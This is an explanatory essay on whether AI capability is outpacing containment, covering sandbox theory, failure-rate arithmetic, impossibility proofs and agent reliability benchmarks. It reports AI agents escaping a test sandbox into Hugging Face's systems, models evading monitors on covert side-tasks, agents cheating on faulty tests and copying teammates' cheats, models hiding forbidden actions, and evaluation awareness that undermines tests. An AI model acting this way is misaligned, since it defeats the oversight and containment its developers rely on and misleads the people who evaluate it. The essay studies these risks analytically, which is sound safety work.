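# Does scaling AI capabilities without matching containment make systems powerful but fragile and untrustworthy?

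## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A recurring claim in AI safety is that developers are making AI systems more capable faster than they are improving the engineering that isolates, limits and monitors those systems, and that the resulting systems are powerful but fragile and untrustworthy. Many people who hold this view also conclude that safety work has to come before highly autonomous AI.

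Parmy Olson made this claim in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, a July 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just confirmed that AI agents it was testing had got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Olson's explanation was that a sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which developers run such tests, is software written by people, so it contains bugs, and AI models are getting better at finding them. She concluded that the leading companies are far from deserving the trust they ask for, and that OpenAI probably shouldn't build systems with advanced hacking abilities if it can't contain them properly.

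A sceptic could point out, from the same column, that OpenAI had reduced certain safeguards for the test and that Olson thought the products ordinary people use were unlikely to behave the same way. She also acknowledged the cynical reading that dramatic stories about powerful AI help the companies that sell it. The incident therefore has at least two possible explanations. Capability may have exceeded the available defences, or a developer may have had defences and not used them. Deciding between these explanations requires a more precise claim than fits in a newspaper column.

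### The terms

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data, and an AI system is a model together with the parts around it, such as a chat window or a content filter. Capability scaling means making AI systems able to do more. The best-known way is to train larger models on more data with more computing power, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The reasoning it writes out during those steps is called its chain of thought.

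*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little to no human oversight. Containment has become a practical matter because an agent can do harm directly, such as by deleting a database, while a chatbot without tools does harm only through the people who read its answers.

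Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The developer might run the agent in a sandbox, where it can't affect the real files, and might cut off its internet access. Safeguards are measures that developers add to a model to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. Monitoring means that a person or another AI model watches the agent while it works, and may read its chain of thought as well as its actions. Alignment is the degree to which the agent tries to do what its developers and users intend. If the agent alters the test so that the broken program passes, it gets a good score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Olson described the Hugging Face breach this way, as cheating on a test for a better score, without malice.

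"Containment" in the narrow sense means technical limits on what a system can reach or affect, such as isolation, network limits and permissions. In the broad sense it covers everything that keeps a system's behaviour and effects within acceptable bounds, including alignment training and incident response. From here on, "containment" has only the narrow meaning, and "safety engineering" refers to the broad one. The distinction matters because a failure of one kind may not be evidence about the other. An agent that leaves its sandbox has defeated containment. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, also lists incidents in which a chatbot supports a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs, which are failures of safety engineering that no sandbox would have stopped.

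### How the claim developed

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, used the narrow meaning and considered a future system able to match people at most mental tasks. They adopted an earlier theory that such a system would come to seek self-preservation and resources whatever its goal, and so would have reason to falsify tests and escape onto the internet. Barriers would let researchers study it despite that risk. They saw barriers as a temporary tool for developing systems with sturdier properties, such as learning what people value and accepting correction, and thought a system with both properties would not need containment.

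They also looked up common sandboxing and virtualisation products in a public database of software flaws and found that every major one had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They therefore proposed layering different kinds of barriers and adding intrusion detection, so that one flaw would not breach the whole container. They thought disconnecting the computers from the internet would not be enough, because a system could still tamper with the tests and the monitors.

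Babcock and his co-authors also sorted containment by how much it burdens its users. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest overhead, such as outside supervision in real time. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superhuman system, for instance by restricting its output to a few yes-or-no answers. They expected competing developers to refuse heavy containment because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. That is already most of an argument about pace, because it means competition discourages the strongest barriers. It was also one of their reasons for starting early, along with the years of independent review that secure software needs.

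The broader version of the claim reached a wide audience in May 2024, when *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI safety research was lagging, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by presenting safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

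Three days before that publication, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control future AI smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, reported that the team never received close to that share. One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

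This testimony describes how one company divided its resources, but it does not show that the company's models were unsafe. In their reply to Leike, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about later ones. They spoke of a "very tight feedback loop" and of "harmony of safety and capabilities". In their view, capability and safety work advance together, and asking which should come first is partly a mistake.

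### Five claims in one

Leike complained about priorities, Olson about sandboxes and trust, and the *Science* authors about a whole field's allocation of effort. These are different assertions, and a person could accept some and reject others. The claim comes apart into five:

1. Capability is growing faster than safety engineering.
2. Capability does not bring safety with it.
3. The mismatch makes systems fragile.
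4. The mismatch makes systems untrustworthy.
5. Safety work should therefore come first.

**Relative growth** is hard to measure because capability and safety have no common unit. Money and publications are easy to count, and the Singapore Consensus states that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. But these are inputs, and a small field could keep up if its methods worked. Results over time would be better evidence, such as models that complete harder tasks each year while the effort needed to get round their safeguards stays flat, or tests that become less informative as models improve. The International AI Safety Report gives evidence similar to the second example, stating that reliable testing before release has become harder. Evidence against the claim would include safeguards that take longer to break with every generation, or a breach rate that falls as agents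 become more capable.

The Singapore Consensus says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. If that is right, safety lags partly because developers don't use the methods they have, and more research alone won't close the gap. This weakens the claim that capability has outrun what engineers know how to do, but it doesn't weaken the criticism of how developers behave and may strengthen it.

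A gap in effort would matter much less if capable systems became safer by themselves. Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* that they mostly won't, and that more computing power and bigger models alone cannot solve the open safety problems. Yet they granted that some aspects of robustness, meaning safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, do improve with scale, while others stay the same or get worse. The answer may therefore differ between safety properties, so each has to be assessed separately. Evidence supports the claim if a property stays flat or declines as capability rises, and counts against it if the property improves at a similar pace. Developers usually give a new model new safety training as well, so a safer successor does not prove that capability made it safer. The most informative comparison would be between models that differ in capability but have had the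 same safety work.

**Fragile** here means performing well under expected conditions but failing badly or unpredictably when conditions change. A reliable system, by contrast, behaves consistently, copes with small changes, and has predictable, mild failures. If success rates rise while consistency barely improves, that supports the claim of fragility, and if both rise together, that counts against it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". The systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

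The claim is that a mismatch between capabilities and containment makes systems fragile and untrustworthy, so jaggedness alone doesn't establish it. Weak systems also fail unpredictably, and nobody blames that on poor containment. A comparison of the same model with and without a given safeguard would show a causal link if failures were rarer or milder with the safeguard. If it made no difference, the fragility would lie in the model, and a better sandbox would at most limit the damage. Containment can also be fragile, as Babcock and colleagues pointed out, because one flaw is enough to defeat a single layer.

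A system is **trustworthy** when others have good grounds to rely on it, which requires both good behaviour and sound evidence of it. A model can therefore fall short without doing anything wrong. For example, the Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it might be in a test when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested it. The remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". Hidden rule-breaking would support the charge of untrustworthiness, and so would tests that cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when observed. Agreement between tests that models fail to recognise and records of what they do in ordinary use would count against the charge, especially if outsiders had checked both.

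Whether a developer deserves trust is a separate question from whether its systems do. Much of Olson's column is about the companies, as is Kahn's reporting on the computing pledge. A company can be candid about an unreliable system or evasive about a good one, so evidence about the company should not count as evidence about the system, or vice versa.

The claim that **safety work should come first** is a recommendation, so no measurement can settle it. Someone could accept all four factual claims and still think, roughly as Altman and Brockman do, that developers learn to make capable systems safe by building and testing them. People also mean different things by "first." Bengio and colleagues asked in *Science* for "if-then" commitments, in which a developer names in advance the safeguards it will require once a model reaches a set level of ability (a capability threshold). Others want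 to halt the most advanced development.

Evidence still bears on the choice. One reason to put safety first would be if holding back until safeguards were ready led a developer to build better ones, with tolerable drawbacks. Reasons against would be if delays produced no better safeguards, or if safety advances depended on studying the more capable model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for complete evidence can leave society exposed.

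Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is the first-named author of the *Science* paper and of both 2026 reports, and other contributors overlap. Agreement among the three documents is therefore some evidence, but weaker than three independent findings would be.

### METR and the AI Security Institute

Much of the evidence comes from two organisations outside the AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It measures what agents can do and, more recently, whether they might take actions no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It takes no funding from AI companies but relies on them for access and for substantial free use of their models. It also prototyped the approach of tying safeguards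 to measured capability, so it is not fully independent of the policies it helps to assess.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests leading models before and after release and researches ways to make them safer. Before it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, it had more than 100 technical specialists and a budget of £66 million a year (AI Security Institute figures). METR counts AISI among its funders and partners, so the two bodies are not wholly separate. AISI's access to models is not guaranteed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, and the British AI minister announced only in October 2026 that AISI had resumed testing them.

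## Theoretical arguments on whether capability outruns containment

The theoretical case for the claim begins with a familiar problem in computer security, that a barrier has to hold at every point because an attacker needs only one flaw and can keep trying. If developers make an AI system more capable without strengthening the barrier, the system can try more ways to get past it, and cleverer ones. There is usually a flaw to find, since Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major sandboxing product.

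Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, sharpens this search argument. Engineers often accept a program that fails on a few strange inputs because those inputs rarely occur by chance. Yao argues that this reasoning fails for a highly capable system whose goals differ from its developers', since such a system would look for whichever of those inputs serve its goals.

The argument is much weaker if someone monitors the agent. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. Without monitoring, a breach is almost certain within 10,000 attempts. Now suppose a monitor catches 1 attempt in 10, and the developer shuts the agent down the first time it is caught. Each attempt is then a hundred times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so the agent has only about a 1% chance of getting through before it is shut down, however many attempts it would otherwise have made.

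So the ratio between those two rates matters more than the number of attempts, and greater capability can change both rates. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small set of customers in April 2026, was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. Outside testers found an early version highly capable of escaping a sandbox through known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new flaw in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic treats the testers' results as a lower bound because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

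### Small risks and many runs

Even without any deliberate search, a small risk adds up when an agent runs often enough. Let p be the chance that one run ends in a particular failure, such as the agent leaving its sandbox. The chance that the run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability of failure per run, p, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 runs is about 63%. Suppose the developer then improves the model until it fails only once in 1,000,000 runs, and customers respond by running it 20 times as much, for 2,000,000 runs. The chance of at least one failure rises to about 86%, and the expected number of failures doubles from one to two, even though each run is ten times less likely to fail.

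Yao does a similar calculation for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion decisions, which gives an error about every 11.6 days. Yao counts each error as a catastrophe, which is a much stronger assumption than the calculation requires.

The formula gives every run the same risk and lets no run affect another, and real agents meet neither condition. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form in which each query to a model has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour:

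1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. If one query in 100,000 always caused a failure and the rest never did, the average risk would be 1 in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would miss the bad one 99% of the time, but finding and fixing it would remove the entire risk. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such cases by measuring how often each test query produced the behaviour and extrapolating from the highest rates. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Rare failures are therefore partly foreseeable, at least when the test queries resemble later ones, which they would not if an attacker adapted.

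Runs also share causes of success and failure. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Some of that agreement may only reflect tasks that are easier or harder than their length suggests, but the practical effect is the same. If the 100,000 runs in the example came in 1,000 groups of 100, and each group failed together or not at all, the chance of any failure would drop from 63% to about 1%, but a failure would involve a hundred agents at once. The average number of failures would still be one, but whoever has to respond might well prefer failures that are scattered.

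One agent's behaviour can also change another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and forbade them to cheat. When the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

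Copying alone doesn't raise the chance of a first failure, since there is nothing to copy until one agent has cheated, but it multiplies the failures that follow. Vaid also found that agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail (14% with six failing teammates, compared with none when the record was empty), which makes a first failure more likely. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

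The same difficulty comes up within a single run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human, so the success rate falls exponentially with task length. In 2026 he abandoned this model and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao then showed that the success curves can't establish a decline either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The curves are therefore a poor basis for estimating the danger of very long runs.

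Whether safeguards fail independently matters most for the standard answer to the search argument, which is to use several layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the seven alignment techniques they examined share many of the conditions under which they fail. However, those techniques were methods of training and design, and the paper did not cover monitoring. A safeguard outside the model, such as a network block, plausibly fails for different reasons than a trained refusal does.

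A second copy of the same model is probably a poor extra safeguard. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents built on one model failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a model from a different vendor reduced the dependence but did not remove it. Bengio and colleagues had warned of such correlated failures in February 2026, while noting that evidence from deployed systems was still limited.

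### How a better-behaved model can be riskier

In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. The company also judged that the model likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. To explain this, it compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

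Part of the explanation is that a more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly. It also tends to work in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow. Because it usually does well, people give it more autonomy and watch it less. After seeing unprecedented reliability in early use, Anthropic's own staff used the model widely, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models.

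The repeated-trials formula is not part of Anthropic's argument, and the twentyfold growth in the example is invented, but the failure rates are of a realistic size. Anthropic reported that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions (1 in 100,000), earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. It saw no clear case in the final version. The formula also leaves out severity. If each failure of the improved model did three times the damage, the expected harm in the example would rise sixfold.

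A better-behaved model is not generally riskier. If use had grown only fivefold, the chance of at least one failure would have fallen from 63% to 39%. The model's developer and its customers decide how often it runs and what access it has.

Containment can also change the result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If every failure in the example were such an attempt, and isolation and monitoring stopped nine in ten, the 86% would fall to about 18%. The argument is therefore best read as a reason why containment has to improve as use expands. Anthropic estimated that overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep the risk low.

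That is one company's judgement of its own product, and the cynical reading Olson mentioned, that companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their models are, applies here too. Still, the company was admitting that its precautions needed to catch up. Developers also cannot count on behaviour improving with every release. In June 2026 Anthropic placed the later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour, though ahead of most earlier Claude models.

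### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some theorists argue that containment can't work even in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base this argument on the halting problem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

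The proof works by contradiction. It assumes a perfect harm-checker, which can tell whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, no perfect harm-checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise, so containment in their sense requires such a checker.

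The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. A barrier that blocks every harmful action and many harmless ones would be safe, but it wouldn't meet the paper's definition of containment. Disconnecting a computer from the network doesn't require predicting what its software will do. The result has also been known since the 1930s to apply to all software, however simple, so it can't show that the gap between capability and containment is growing.

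Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that people run billions of programs without proof of safety, and that engineers prove properties of restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. They replied that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, because to solve them it would need the state of the world as input. This claim about usefulness may well be right, but the theorem doesn't support it.

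An impossibility result about all possible programs leaves room for guarantees about particular ones. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that a procedure may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but suggest that developers could build systems out of parts with proven properties, or at least make sure that a system always stops. A checker can then examine the system's output and substitute a harmless default if the output fails.

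A language model that answers one prompt within a fixed length always stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not, unless the developer also caps the total number of steps. Someone also has to write the program that checks for harm, which requires defining harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

Yao's paper makes five impossibility claims of varying strength. The most conventional concerns how hard it is to verify that a system is safe on every possible input. Yao shows that this problem is coNP-complete, and computer scientists believe no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. But some systems might take only a few seconds to check while others take longer than the age of the universe, and a developer can choose to build systems that are quick to check.

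Other claims depend heavily on their assumptions. One theorem implies that for a system with four yes-or-no inputs, only 1 in 65,536 possible behaviours is safe, and that this share falls sharply as inputs are added. Yao gets this figure by assuming that exactly one behaviour is safe. If safety meant avoiding one bad answer to one combination of inputs, half of all behaviours would qualify. In Yao's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly drawn simple policies kept the chance of a hazard below 1%. That share is small, but developers train models rather than picking them at random.

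The claim most relevant to pace is Yao's argument that training for capability works against safety, because it rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Yao outlines why this might happen, but the outline falls well short of a proof. (Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, asserts something similar by analogy with intelligent criminals who pass psychological tests.) Yao discusses impossibility but describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility". Yao's paper ends with a choice between limiting capability, accepting risks that nobody can rule out, and inventing systems that are safe by construction.

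### Reasons to expect containment and safety to keep up

Some limits hold no matter how capable the system is. An agent that can only answer yes or no can't delete a database itself, however well it reasons. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the software between an agent and the outside world can enforce limits on the agent's actions whatever the model does, as long as every outside effect passes through that software.

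The search argument applies again to that proviso, because flaws in the operating system or the hardware can open a route around the interface, and a more capable system is more likely to find them. An agent can also do damage with actions its developer allows, such as editing the wrong files. An interface that checks actions also won't detect a false answer.

Because some limits hold however capable an agent is, containment doesn't have to fail as capability rises. But these limits guarantee less as developers permit more actions, and developers permit more because they want the agent to do more. The limits therefore don't resolve Babcock and colleagues' worry that competing developers will refuse the strictest ones.

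Capability and safety can also improve together. An agent that better understands an instruction such as "repair the program, but leave the tests alone" is both more useful and less likely to do something unwanted. Dung and Mai give the example of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to favour the higher-rated ones. This can make answers safer, and developers also use it to make raw models more helpful and easier to use. Its cost is moderate, and it has become a standard step in building language models. That is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between training for capability and training for safety.

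But following instructions helps only when the instructions are good, and a model can understand a rule and still break it. Every agent in Vaid's experiments was told not to cheat, but in most of the models Vaid tested, many agents cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

The market is another reason for optimism, but mainly about failures that customers notice. Customers pay for dependable products, and a company whose agents delete its customers' files will lose those customers. The incentive to prevent rare failures is weak. A customer who runs an agent 1,000 times a year has about a 1% chance of encountering a 1-in-100,000 failure that year, and about a 0.1% chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000,000, so very few customers could tell the two products apart from experience. When a failure harms an outsider, as it did Hugging Face, the developer's own customers may have nothing to complain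 about. Dung and Mai call what a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance, a "safety tax", and they expect developers to be more tempted to skip it the higher it gets.

### Where the two sides would expect different evidence

If the search argument is right, more capable models should start finding new flaws in sandboxes that are properly configured and up to date, with less effort each generation. If limits at the interface hold, escapes should keep coming from known flaws, configuration mistakes and protections that someone switched off. The causes of the 2026 breaches are therefore more informative than their number.

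Both sides could accept that failures per run are falling, but they disagree about the total number of failures. The mountaineering analogy would fit if serious incidents became more frequent even as the failure rate dropped, while a total that stayed flat as use multiplied would count against it. The question stays open if developers publish only failure rates.

The instruction-following argument implies that, of two models with the same safety training, the more capable one will be more consistent and break fewer explicit rules. Yao's account of training implies the opposite.

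If customer demand is enough to make agents safer, rare failures and failures that hurt outsiders should decline about as fast as the everyday errors customers complain about. If it isn't, agents will become noticeably more pleasant to use while rare failures decline slowly or not at all.

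## Benchmark tests of whether more capable agents are more reliable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and developers usually compare AI agents by the percentage of tasks each one completes. That percentage has risen quickly, but a customer can't tell from it whether an agent that succeeded at a task today will succeed at it tomorrow, or whether its failures will waste a minute or delete a database.

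*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The Princeton University group presented the final version of the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

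Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable, but their evidence came from an earlier generation of models. The Princeton study is a more current test of whether more capable agents are more reliable. It covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. It also can't detect hidden aims because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

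### What the study measured

The study tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions are fairly easy for people but require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service. The Princeton group used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds. The group kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

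Rabanser and colleagues chose what to measure by looking at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
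| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How much the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
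| | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when the agent did break a rule |

Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded the instructions to imitate the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users. It also judged whether agents had broken rules. To measure predictability, each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. By then the agent may already have issued a refund, but a person can still be called in to check.

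A model's overall reliability score is the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

### How outcome consistency works

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Results vary most when p is one half, where the variance p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4. The metric divides the actual variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

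1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is its success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds 8 times in 10 on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task and (2p − 1)² equals 1 in both cases. Both agents are 80% accurate, but the second one's owner can learn which tasks to give to a person instead.

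The consistency figures in the February 2026 preprint are wrong because its formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the group corrected it in the final version. The corrected score still slightly overstates agents' consistency because five runs are a small sample. An agent whose every result was a coin flip should score 0 but would average 0.20.

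An agent can also score high on consistency by failing consistently. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, among the highest in Princeton University's results for that benchmark. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0 for an agent that is right half the time, and 0.36 for one that is right 80% of the time. A model that improves from very poor to middling can therefore become less consistent because it no longer fails every time.

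### Results by dimension

The group publishes its scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Google's models allow the clearest before-and-after comparison, because the dashboard lists two pairs of them, released about a year apart, on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
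|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
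| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

**Consistency** improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. This matters in some jobs. For example, a sales agent that sometimes charges the card before checking the stock could, if interrupted, leave a customer charged for an unavailable item. In other jobs the variation may be harmless or even useful, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users who value flexibility leave out the metrics that compare actions across runs.

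Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more. The minimum set by accuracy could also explain this, since some of the smaller models also fail most consistently. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

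**Predictability** improved only in calibration, meaning that newer models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate. Their confidence ratings have not become consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination scores measure this ability, and random confidence ratings would score 0.5. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52. A company that sent Gemini 3.5 Flash's least confident customer-service cases to a human reviewer would catch barely more errors than by picking cases at random.

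**Robustness** was high almost everywhere, though the fault test was mild. According to the published protocol, the test software disrupts one call in five but retries it up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls fail for good. Rewording the instructions produced much larger differences between models. On GAIA, asking the same question in a casual style cut some models' accuracy by a third and barely affected others. Most of the leading models lost less accuracy on τ-bench, probably because a misread request there still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas on the open web it can send the agent on a different search.

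**Safety** here means following the rules of the job and keeping failures mild. It improved clearly on τ-bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro broke no rules in 88% of its tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke none in 94%. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GAIA is a weak test of safety because answering questions gives an agent few rules to break, and nearly every model scored 0.99 or 1.00.

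### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it with the other three dimensions could hide rare, severe failures. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. An agent might score 0.90 on each of the other dimensions but do something catastrophic, such as deleting a customer's database, in one task in 100. Its safety score would be 0.99, and including that in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.90 to about 0.92.

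Safety engineers avoid this by setting separate limits for the worst outcomes. Aviation, for instance, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same pattern in agents, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

The benchmarks are far too small to measure rare failures. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of not appearing in them. The safety results therefore concern common, mostly minor violations. They can't confirm or refute the argument that small risks add up when an agent runs millions of times.

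### Whether reliability is rising slowly or standing still

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, averaged 16.7% accuracy and an overall reliability of 0.69 across both benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, averaged 80.0% accuracy and a reliability of 0.85. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rose by 63 points and reliability by 16.

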